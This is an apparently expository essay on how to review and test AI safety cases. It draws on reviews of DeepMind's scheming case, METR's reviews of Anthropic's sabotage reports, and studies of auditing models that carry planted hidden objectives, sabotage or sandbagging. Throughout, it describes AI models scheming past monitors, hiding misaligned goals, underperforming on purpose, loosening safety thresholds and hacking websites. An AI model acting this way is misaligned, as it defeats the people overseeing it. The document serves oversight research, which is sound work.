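The argument is valid, so the conclusion is as well supported as the premises. The compliance premise (the first line) is about one system, and the group can support it with training records, logs and signed forms, which fill most of the 40 pages. The sufficiency premise (the second line) is about every system that anyone might run under these rules. It restates the original coverage claim at the highest level, and the group spends one page on it.

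One counterexample would refute the sufficiency premise. Suppose again that the group had withdrawn version 2.9 because it often placed orders in the wrong record. If version 2.9 had complied with every rule at the time, it would be a counterexample, because it followed the framework and was still unacceptably risky.

The group might answer that version 2.9 can't have been following the framework, since the framework requires agents to be safe. This makes the sufficiency premise true by definition, but it makes the compliance premise harder to establish. The group could no longer use logs and signed forms to show that version 3.2 follows the framework, because following it would now include being safe.

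AI developers would face the same problem if they argued this way. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers misuse, automated machine-learning research and misalignment. Barrett and colleagues note that it omits harm from mistakes and harm from misuse combined with misalignment. A model could therefore meet all the framework's requirements and still cause harm in one of those ways.

A narrower premise would be better. The group could claim that an agent of this kind is acceptably safe on these wards if certain named controls work, and then provide evidence that they do.

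### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it could get around oversight unnoticed as well as the best humans can (stealth) and had at least a basic working knowledge of what it is and where it is running (situational awareness). DeepMind uses tests to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks these abilities.

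Six people reviewed this case, each working about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset any bias DeepMind's authors had towards finding it safe.

The reviewers could not tell whether the case supported a decision to deploy or was research. DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but a later document describes this part of DeepMind's framework as exploratory. The case's top claim is that even a misaligned "AI model X in deployment Y" would be unable to do severe harm, where X and Y are placeholders. The text of the paper is mostly about harm through scheming, which is much narrower than severe harm in general.

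"Deployment" was also unclear. DeepMind says the case applies to internal deployment. That could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use.

DeepMind does not define severe harm in the case. In another paper, it says that the threshold "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide". That is a reasonable view of who should set society's standards, but reviewers can't check a claim about severe harm without a definition. Barrett and colleagues therefore defined it themselves as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

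The reviewers identified 11 components that an internal deployment would probably contain, including the language model, memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people who approve the work. DeepMind's tests examined only the language model. The other components could supply some of what it lacks. For example, a prompt could contain details about the company's network, or software could chain harmless-looking actions into a harmful sequence.

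**Ways to cause harm.** Instead of relying on DeepMind's threat models, the team worked out four pathways of its own:

- A misaligned model weakens safety systems during routine work, perhaps by loosening a threshold in the code that scores safety tests, and a later model takes advantage.
- Staff come to rely on AI so heavily that they no longer understand their systems well enough to step in.
- A misaligned model uses its access to cause harm directly.
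- An employee's mistake gives a model too much freedom, such as a test environment with a privileged account and an open internet connection.

The second and fourth pathways don't require a model that is stealthy or aware of its situation, so they would remain even if DeepMind's test results were entirely correct. They count against the case if DeepMind meant it to cover accidents, but the reviewers could not establish whether it did. The fourth was worth worrying about either way. Later in 2026, Anthropic disclosed the incidents described above, in which models under test had unintended internet access and hacked real websites.

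**Counter-examples.** DeepMind's requirement for expert-level stealth assumes that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers give two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to a powerful system caused the harm without stealth when ordinary controls failed.

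Knight Capital is a weak example because its $460 million loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. CrowdStrike meets that threshold, but both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind's argument is about deliberate harm. A saboteur needs at least some stealth to make a bad change look innocent enough to pass review. I think CrowdStrike still shows that a saboteur may need far less stealth than the best humans have, which is enough to undermine DeepMind's threshold.

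DeepMind gave little support for the threshold. It labels its evidence on human oversight "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found no formal threat model and no worked examples, only a short analogy with employees. For situational awareness, DeepMind refers to expert consensus and cites two sources. The reviewers concluded that these support, at most, the weaker claim that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety.

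**What the tests support.** Barrett and colleagues asked how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false. They considered whether the tasks represented the ability in question, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to deployment. They gave the answers in words because they thought that any numbers would be too subjective:

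| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from DeepMind's tests |
|---|---|
| It does not reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It does not reliably show the kinds of situational awareness these tasks measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The safety case requires the claims about deployment. The two reviewers who assessed the evidence said the exercise forced them to examine it carefully, but the ratings were not directly useful to them.

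The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on the safety case. The first is that the tests can't establish that the abilities are absent, partly because DeepMind doesn't prove that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. The second is that DeepMind doesn't specify the human oversight it relies on, and that people who supervise AI get tired, trust automation too much and may face more output than they can review. The third is that regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices never accept product testing alone, and also expect evidence about how the organisation builds and runs the product.

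DeepMind had a limited part in the review. It clarified the top claim before the work began and could comment on a draft. The reviewers understood from this that DeepMind had made the top claim broad on purpose, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind had already published at least eight of the objections, or defeaters, on the reviewers' list, including that AI agents act faster than people and that the stealth tests may be too specific. It still expected the case to hold in the near future, but did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

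Some of the criticisms depend on the standard the reviewers chose. The reviewers, including Bloomfield, who co-developed the method, held the case to the standard for a high-stakes deployment decision. Their complaints about missing notation and engineering documents would matter much less if the case were only research. They also object that DeepMind tries to show that the model lacks stealth *or* situational awareness, when their guidance prefers arguments in which every branch has to hold. Lacking either ability would be enough if severe harm required both, but that premise is the weak point of the argument.

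### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. In that report, Anthropic defines sabotage as autonomous action by a model that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic covers the same eight pathways as in the August report described earlier and makes four general claims: its training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, its assessment found no evidence of them, Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment, and the model's limits and Anthropic's safeguards make ambitious harm very difficult.

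METR gave each claim separate grades for how clearly Anthropic presented its evidence, how well the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed. It found no "critical issues", which would have made it significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. A "significant issue" creates real uncertainty about a claim without changing that conclusion.

| Claims | Number graded | Significant issues with reasoning | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain |
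|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The eight pathways, and whether they are enough | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| The four general claims | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

METR rated the presentation of evidence as sufficient wherever it gave a grade. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible" but found significant issues in the reasoning for that conclusion, a difference that a single overall grade would not have shown.

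The uncertain claim is that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR agreed that the assessment had found no evidence of such goals, but that finding is much less reassuring if the model might have been able to hide them. METR suspected that the model could recognise artificial test scenarios. It also knew of mildly misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and so thought there might be more. Anthropic also hadn't said how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count as a sign of dangerous goals, so it is hard to say what result could have counted against the claim.

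METR's other main objection was about capabilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not do too much by itself. METR did not trust this survey to catch worrying new abilities. The report also contained few testable predictions about long tasks.

An error in one experiment can change how much a reviewer trusts the others. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments, on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

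METR accepted that low risk on all eight pathways would indicate low sabotage risk overall. I would give this agreement less weight than METR's objections, because people who read a list tend to miss what it leaves out. The team reviewing DeepMind's case wrote its own list and found pathways that DeepMind's argument did not address.

METR also said that some of its confidence came from outside Anthropic's argument, because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic display of new abilities. The strength of this evidence depends on the pathway. If the model were prone to crude, immediate sabotage, a few weeks without a major incident would be somewhat surprising. If it were planting backdoors for later models or quietly holding back effort on safety research, those weeks would look the same as if it were harmless, so the likelihood ratio would be close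 to one. Public use also can't support the original decision to release a model, because it only happens afterwards.

METR doesn't always find that a report supports its conclusion. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk from automated research and development. METR then wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

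By October, METR still agreed with Anthropic, but with more reservations. In METR's review of the August report, Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than readers would expect.

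METR agreed in both March and October, but that agreement has an important limit. The argument that a model is safe because it can't do much harm no longer holds once the model can, and developers are working to make their models more capable. Models may already be close to that point. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

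### Whether safety cases help

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, accept safety cases in principle but criticise how AI researchers use them. In engineering, they write, work on a safety case begins with the system's development and continues until its retirement. Engineers identify hazards, assess and control the risks, decide how much risk is acceptable and record this as they go. AI researchers usually begin a safety case when a finished model is ready for release, and conclude that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, so a test flight without a crash is only part of the argument for their safety.

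They also question the reason AI researchers often give for adopting safety cases, which is their long history in dangerous industries (the first formal ones in the UK were for nuclear power, in 1965). If the AI versions leave out the methods those industries used, that history does little to support them. Some of the differences are basic. One AI example attaches evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough.

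Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to safety cases as a method. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they harm their users' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. A team that has to argue for safety may look for evidence that fits its argument and stop when the argument seems complete. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. They think Greenblatt's criticism does apply to the AI versions, which could become "paper safety", meaning documents used to approve a decision without examining it.

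Defenders can also argue that writing out a case exposes its gaps, and the DeepMind review is good evidence for that. Barrett and colleagues praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure, its reliance on tests and some of its weaknesses. They could challenge the premise about human oversight because DeepMind stated it as a separate claim. An ordinary launch announcement might have left that premise out. Even so, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that companies yet make claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify.

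Exposing a gap doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. DeepMind published several of its own defeaters and left them unresolved. A much worse example comes from one of the industries that AI researchers cite as a model.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems had presented its part of the work as finished when about 40% of the hazards were still open and about 30% were unclassified. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully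 for 30 years, and treated the case as paperwork.

Greenblatt's side can point out that the case gave people false confidence in a dangerous aircraft, and defenders can reply that Haddon-Cave thought a careful case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the accident. I think the review is most awkward for Feakins and colleagues, because the Nimrod team had a hazard list and an independent adviser, and belonged to the engineering tradition that they want AI developers to learn from. Adopting that tradition's methods would improve AI safety cases, but it won't help if the people writing them have already decided that the system is safe.

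The Nimrod review also shows the risk of relying on a good record, since 30 years of flying had not shown that the aircraft was free of the fire hazard. METR also relied on a good record, though with far more care than the Nimrod team, because it disclosed how much the quiet weeks affected its judgement.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that people would focus on managing a system's risks rather than showing that it is safe. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence later considered and rejected risk cases, although some AI researchers have since recommended reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case.

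One accident can't show how often safety cases succeed or fail. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued that there was no good evidence either way, because most papers on the subject gave opinions or explained how to write a case. She was particularly worried about confirmation bias. Engineers asked to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that it is, while those asked to show that it is unsafe will look for different evidence and interpret the same results differently. The DeepMind reviewers followed her advice and set out to show that the system was unsafe.

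It is therefore too early to say that safety cases make AI systems safer. They make the reasoning easier to check, but this is useful only if someone outside the team checks it and has the authority to require revisions.

### An order for the checks

The DeepMind reviewers noticed many of the main problems on their first independent reading, before the weeks of structured analysis. They later wrote that, had they been working closely with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. A reviewer can save a lot of time by starting with the checks that are most likely to end the review:

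1. Find out which decision the case supports, and whether the top claim fixes the system, setting, severity and period. If it doesn't, send the case back.
2. List ways the system could cause harm before reading the developer's list, then compare the two.
3. Find the premise that connects the framework, or the threat model, to safety. Look for one real system or incident that contradicts it.
4. At each step, assume that all the smaller claims are true and ask whether the larger claim could still be false.
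5. For each piece of evidence, compare what the developer tested with what people will use, and ask how likely the same result would be if the claim were false.
6. List the defeaters, including the developer's own, and record which ones have an answer.
7. Give separate verdicts on whether the case supports its conclusion and whether the conclusion is probably true. State what would make each verdict expire.

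Two people should do the fourth and sixth checks separately before comparing notes, as the DeepMind reviewers did for the initial reading.

The hospital's case has 12 steps below its two main premises. Seven support the compliance premise, and six of these stand. The exception is the pharmacists' log, because of the orders placed during outages. The other five support the sufficiency premise:

| Step | The group's evidence | Open defeater |
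|---|---|---|
| The list contains the relevant hazards | The authors' list of 24 | A second team found 8 more, and about 8 others are probably missing |
| The rules deal with each hazard | Six scenarios | The rules failed in 8 of 15 cases written by outsiders |
| The agent rarely does anything harmful | 520 clean prompts | Nobody checked the scorer or ran the test on a faulty version |
| The controls stop the failures that do occur | The pharmacists' log | Pharmacists who sign without reading would produce the same log |
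| Suspending the agent stops it at once | Records of nine planned suspensions, all complete within a minute | None |

The sufficiency premise needs all five of its steps, and only one stands. That figure is more useful than the overall count of 7 out of 12 (58%), which the group could truthfully report to its board, because the six sound compliance steps can't make up for the four failed sufficiency steps. The reviewer should report that the case does not support its conclusion. This leaves open whether the agent is safe, since most of the defeaters are doubts that a good test could still remove.

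The group's case looked complete because every claim had a reference beside it. Several features should make a reviewer suspicious of a case like this:

| What the reviewer sees | What may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Most of the pages document compliance | The authors have barely argued that compliance is enough |
| Each claim has evidence but no argument | The evidence may be about something else |
| The same test supports several steps | One flaw in the test would undermine all of them |
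| The authors wrote every defeater and answered every one | Nobody else has tried to break the case |
| Defeaters remain open, with no estimate of the risk they leave | Nobody has decided whether that risk is acceptable |
| Years without an accident stand in for a hazard analysis | The hazard may be rare, or conditions may have changed |
| The case has no expiry date and no conditions for reopening it | It may describe a system that no longer exists |
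| Writing the case led to no change in the system or its launch date | The authors may have settled the conclusion first |

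## Testing the framework itself

An experiment could settle two of the four open steps in the hospital's safety case: whether the rules deal with each hazard, and whether the controls stop the failures that occur. The group's own evidence can't settle either, so the reviewer needs to test the rules and the people who apply them.

| Test | Procedure | What it can show | Staff time in the hospital example |
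|---|---|---|---|
| Back-test | Raters apply the written rules to real past incidents | Whether the rules would have called for action | About 40 hours |
| Planted failures | An auditor secretly puts errors into the wards' work | Whether staff and controls catch errors | About 40 hours |
| Comparative trial | Wards chosen at random work under a different arrangement | Whether the arrangement makes a difference | About 300 hours |

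### Back-tests on real incidents

A back-test applies a framework's written rules to past incidents that the framework's authors did not choose. The hospital's reviewer first writes down a sampling rule. The rule covers every report from January 2025 to November 2026 of an AI agent changing a record or carrying out an instruction when it should not have. The reports come from two named public databases and from AI companies' own disclosures. A computer then draws 30 of these reports at random. Because the rule is written first, nobody can drop an incident after noticing that the framework would have missed it.

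An assistant cuts each report off at the last moment when somebody could still have prevented the harm, then adds 30 ordinary cases from the logs of similar systems, written up in the same format. Two raters read all 60 cases in random order and decide for each one whether the hospital's rules would have required someone to check or stop the agent. At 20 minutes a case, this takes the two raters 40 hours in total.

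The rules flag 21 of the 30 incidents (70%) and 12 of the 30 ordinary cases (40%). The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75, with a 95% range of roughly 1.1 to 2.9. A flag therefore raises the odds that a case will end badly, but not by much.

The 70% is not enough to judge the rules by, although the group would have liked to report only that figure. A rule that told staff to stop everything would flag 100% of incidents and still be useless. Suppose one action in 1,000 on the wards would lead to an incident. Out of 100,000 actions, the hospital's rules would flag 70 of the 100 dangerous ones and 39,960 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Staff would get about 570 false alarms for each real one, and they would soon stop reading them.

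Hindsight bias is the most common fault in a back-test. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so a rater who knows that an agent deleted a database will see warnings throughout the earlier log. Cutting off the ending helps, but the assistant also knows the ending and may keep only the details that point to it, so the assistant should keep everything recorded before the cut-off. The reviewer can also show the endings to a separate pair of raters. If they flag more incidents than the first pair, the difference is a rough measure of the bias.

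Under-reporting is harder to fix. Anthropic overlooked its models' intrusions into real websites until a later review, so no back-test before then could have included them. Databases mostly contain incidents that somebody noticed, and rules probably flag those more easily than unnoticed ones, such as an allergy disappearing from a patient's record. The 70% figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

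The framework's authors may also have read about the most famous incidents and written rules to suit them, so the reviewer should report separately how the rules perform on incidents that became public after the authors finished writing.

### Planted failures on the wards

Raters in a back-test apply the rules at a desk, with time to think. An auditor can find out what happens on a ward by planting errors there without telling the staff who are supposed to catch them.

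The hospital's auditor plants 20 errors over six weeks, on day and night shifts. Fourteen are wrong drug orders and six are wrong changes to records, such as a deleted allergy. A second pharmacist knows about each one and reverses it before it can affect a patient. The hospital's managers have approved the exercise and promised not to discipline anyone over the results. The auditor and the second pharmacist each spend about an hour per error, or about 40 hours in total between them.

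Staff catch 13 of the 20 errors, or 65%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 41% to 85%. They catch 12 of the 14 wrong drug orders but only one of the six wrong changes to records, because no pharmacist reviews record changes. An auditor who planted only wrong drug orders could have reported a catch rate of about 86%, so auditors should set the mix of errors in advance, based on the hazard list.

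Catching an error is also different from reporting it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, treats these as separate steps with separate probabilities. In five of the 13 catches, the pharmacist corrected the error and told nobody, so the AI safety lead had no reason to suspend the agent. The protocol also calls for the rate of false flags alongside the rate of detection. The hospital would therefore count the correct orders that pharmacists stopped during the same six weeks.

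Staff may hear about the exercise, and those who expect planted errors will read more carefully than usual. Planting a few errors over many weeks gives a more representative result than planting 20 in one day. Knowing whether the planted errors resemble real ones is harder, and software engineers have studied that problem for much longer than hospitals have.

### What software testers found out about coverage

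In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a program, such as turning a plus sign into a minus, and engineers count how many of the altered versions their tests catch. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, explain why engineers use artificial faults. A good set of tests finds real faults, but usually nobody knows all the real faults in a program. For the same reason, the hospital can't count the errors it missed last year.

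Programmers also have a measure that takes less work, code coverage, which is the share of a program's code that the tests run. The hospital group means something similar when it says that a control runs for each hazard. But a test can run a line of code without checking that the result is right, much as a pharmacist can sign an order without reading it.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) examined whether sets of tests with higher coverage find more faults in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. A 2021 blog post of the same name on It Will Never Work in Theory quotes their conclusions. Coverage had a moderate to high correlation with fault-finding when they ignored the number of tests, but typically a low to moderate one when they held that number fixed. Larger sets of tests run more code and also find more faults, so much of coverage's apparent predictive power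 came from the number of tests.

A second study at the same conference, *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), reached a result more favorable to coverage by asking a different question. It starts from the observation that developers seldom compare several sets of tests for one program and instead want to know whether the one set they have is any good. Across many open-source projects, the share of program statements that the tests ran predicted the detection of planted faults better than other kinds of coverage did.

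The two results are compatible. Low coverage is a useful warning that the tests have neglected something, but teams still need to plant faults and count how many the tests catch, because high coverage is a poor substitute for that. The hospital should interpret its own coverage percentage the same way.

Planted faults can also mislead if they are unlike real ones. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to assess how well a set of test goals represents a given fault. The hospital has no such method, but it can at least base its planted errors on reports from its own wards.

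### Searching for faults planted in AI models

AI researchers test auditors by training a model to have a hidden fault and asking the auditors to find it. Such models can also serve as positive controls in a red-team study.

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), with four human teams. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same challenge to an AI agent. *AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Their test models included three trained to sabotage the company's work and two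 that were not. The auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* looked for models that underperformed on purpose.

| Exercise | Auditor | Planted faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams succeeded | Not measured |
| Anthropic | AI agent | 13% of single runs; 42% when many runs pooled their findings | Not measured in this challenge |
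| *AuditBench* | AI agent | 35.5% by chatting with the model; 58.0% with the best extra tool | Not measurable, since every model had a fault |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | One team with several methods | No reliable detection | The most promising method was prone to them |

The percentages are not comparable. The *AuditBench* agent could submit ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any one was right, which is a generous scoring rule. Its success also depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. Averaged across all the tools, its success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest.

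The exercise by Treutlein and colleagues comes closest to testing a working oversight arrangement. The human auditor was Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. Using about 2,100 transcripts produced by an automated auditor, he classified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It had recorded incriminating behaviour by the other two, but averaging thousands of transcripts hid it. A hospital that monitors its agents through a dashboard of averages could miss its worst cases in the same way.

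Three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and two clean models provide very little evidence about the false alarm rate. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide. Treutlein and colleagues say so in their title, and they propose trying subtler sabotage, concealment and recognition of the test next.

Results like these depend on which faults the researchers plant. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained medical models to have one of three biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models and found the racial bias most often, the gender bias less often, and the age bias least often. How closely a model still resembled the original also mattered, though not in a consistent direction. A tool that reads a model's internal activity found less of the gender bias in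 models that had kept more of their ability to chat, but more of the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy. These are correlations, but they suggest that a reviewer can't correct for unrealistic faults by applying a standard reduction to the results.

### Comparing one arrangement with another

We can't tell from the hospital's 65% alone whether a different arrangement would do better. That requires a comparison, and *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) includes a simple design for one. Machine-learning researchers look for errors planted in an AI-written paper, some with the help of an AI audit agent and some without. They all receive the same corrupted paper and code, so a difference in the results can't come from one group having harder errors.

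In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with AI agents in place of staff. Earlier work had found that a team of agents can behave less safely than a single agent running on the same model. The researchers wanted to know why, and which ways of organising the team would help.

In the first task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of which 28 were sepsis cases. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to decide which to sacrifice. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so catching the required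 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average.

In the second task, they wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles from a pool of 90, half of which were misinformation. The safety goal allowed at most 5% misinformation, and the business goal required five million views. A list of 50 could not meet either goal. Only 45 of the articles were accurate, so any list of 50 had to include at least five pieces of misinformation, or 10%, and even the 50 most popular articles had only about 4.3 million views in total.

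The basic team had a manager and eight coders. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder, and the coders could not message one another. The researchers then varied this arrangement:

- A group chat let all nine agents raise problems with one another.
- Reviewers had to approve each part. In some versions these were separate agents, in others the coders or the manager, and they looked either at general quality or at the safety of the whole system.
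- Every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, or had to pass any concerns to the manager.
- One coder was the safety lead, with authority to change any file.
- The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing the work.
- The team had both a safety lead and a specification.

Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random and tested them on five Claude models, running most combinations of arrangement and model about 30 times. They also ran a single agent with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety, which let them check whether an arrangement did more than remind the agents to care about safety.

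With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the basic team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. But capability did not predict the gap in general, because Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on the news task, at three points.

Averaged over the five models, these were the gains in safety score over the basic team:

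| Arrangement | Sepsis task (points) | News task (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The group chat did not reliably improve scores. On the sepsis task, it raised the score by 54 points with Mythos Preview but lowered it by three with Opus 4.6. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and neither did making every coder responsible for safety. Naming a safety lead worked well on the sepsis task but had almost no effect on the news task, while the specification gave a modest gain on both. Only the combination of a safety lead and the specification came fairly consistently close to the single agent's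 score, and even that closed only part of the gap on the news task with Opus 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues think the main cause is diffusion of responsibility. To check, they had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Agents in basic teams did these things less often. On the sepsis task, the single agent's advantage fell from 24 points to four once the analysis controlled for the three behaviours. The safety lead's gain shrank similarly, but the specification's hardly changed, so the specification probably worked by making the coders more cautious. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and that result was not statistically significant.

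This explanation is less well supported than the comparison, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours. The model that read the transcripts also knew each run's final score, so hindsight could have biased its labels, which a back-test is meant to avoid. It had to support each label with a quotation, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

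In a third set of tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals for a range of clients. One was a car plant with a waste problem, and another wanted to get around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score above the single agent's, and adding a specification raised it further. Most of the other models had less room to improve.

The study covers only Claude models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic. The safety score also rewards caution, so a program that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis but miss the cost goal completely. The researchers therefore also reported the business scores. Similarly, a hospital should count delayed treatment alongside the errors its staff catch.

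AI coders are poor stand-ins for nurses and pharmacists, but the result suggests an experiment the hospital could run. In the outsiders' cases, three failures happened because nobody on duty at night or the weekend could suspend the agent. The hospital could randomly choose half its wards to have a safety lead with that power on every shift, then plant the same errors on all its wards. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 65% to 85%, it would need about 73 planted errors in each group, or about 300 hours of staff time at two hours per error. The true numbers would be higher, because errors on the same ward aren't independent and staff who move between wards take their habits with them.

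### Evidence from use, and trials that nobody has run

Most hospitals will have records of use long before they have a trial. Shah and colleagues report such records for Hyperscribe. Its developers collect clinicians' complaints, change the software and score each new version on a fixed set of 823 cases. Between September and December 2025, error reports fell from 78.6% of clinicians' comments to 30.0%. The median score rose from 84% to 95% over seven versions. Clinicians spent 919 hours on the scoring guides and related work, and the computing cost about $25,000.

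These figures show that the process ran, which is coverage at the operating level, but they are weak evidence that it caused the improvement. The first four versions scored between 83% and 84%, although three of them included changes to the prompts or the software's structure. The score jumped with the fifth version, when the developers switched to newer language models, which a hospital with no governance process could also have done. Shah and colleagues say the switch probably mattered more than the other changes.

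There were also only 107 clinician comments, and the percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The study had no comparison group, and several of its authors, including the first, work for the company that makes Hyperscribe.

Two other proposals from 2026 include plans for a proper comparison. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts bank regulation to AI companies, with stricter safeguards for riskier systems and a central body that receives warnings. He proposes exercises in which some responders follow his framework and others follow current practice. He would measure how quickly they assess a threat and how many countermeasures they adopt. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, proposes a method for recognising coordinated manipulation online before anyone knows who is behind it.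 His tabletop exercise would compare it with two existing approaches, including on how often analysts blame someone too early. He also wants to check the method on financial panics and genuine protest movements, which would serve the same purpose as the ordinary cases in a back-test.

Both papers state that they have no results yet. Naming the comparison and the measures in advance is better than calling two chosen case studies a validation, but a plan is not evidence that a framework works. Neither plan specifies the number of participants or a result that would count against the framework, and a reviewer should ask for both before the exercise starts.

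### Keeping some tests back

As with the scenarios, the hospital can't reuse the same 20 planted errors once it has trained its staff on the seven they missed. It needs a held-out test, with cases that weren't used to build or repair the framework.

Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, show that a score on familiar cases can be misleading. When they trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour, the models' scores on that test improved but their results on separate audits did not. Some less direct training carried over better. For example, teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Someone who saw only the test scores could not have told which kind of training had changed the models' behaviour more widely.

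Test developers can also make the mistake of evaluating a tool on the cases they used to develop it. Anthropic acknowledges that it used the challenge from Marks and colleagues both to develop its auditing agent and to measure it, so the 42% result may be too high for other models. The *AuditBench* team was more careful and tuned its tools on only 12 of the 56 models, but its overall success rates appear to include those 12.

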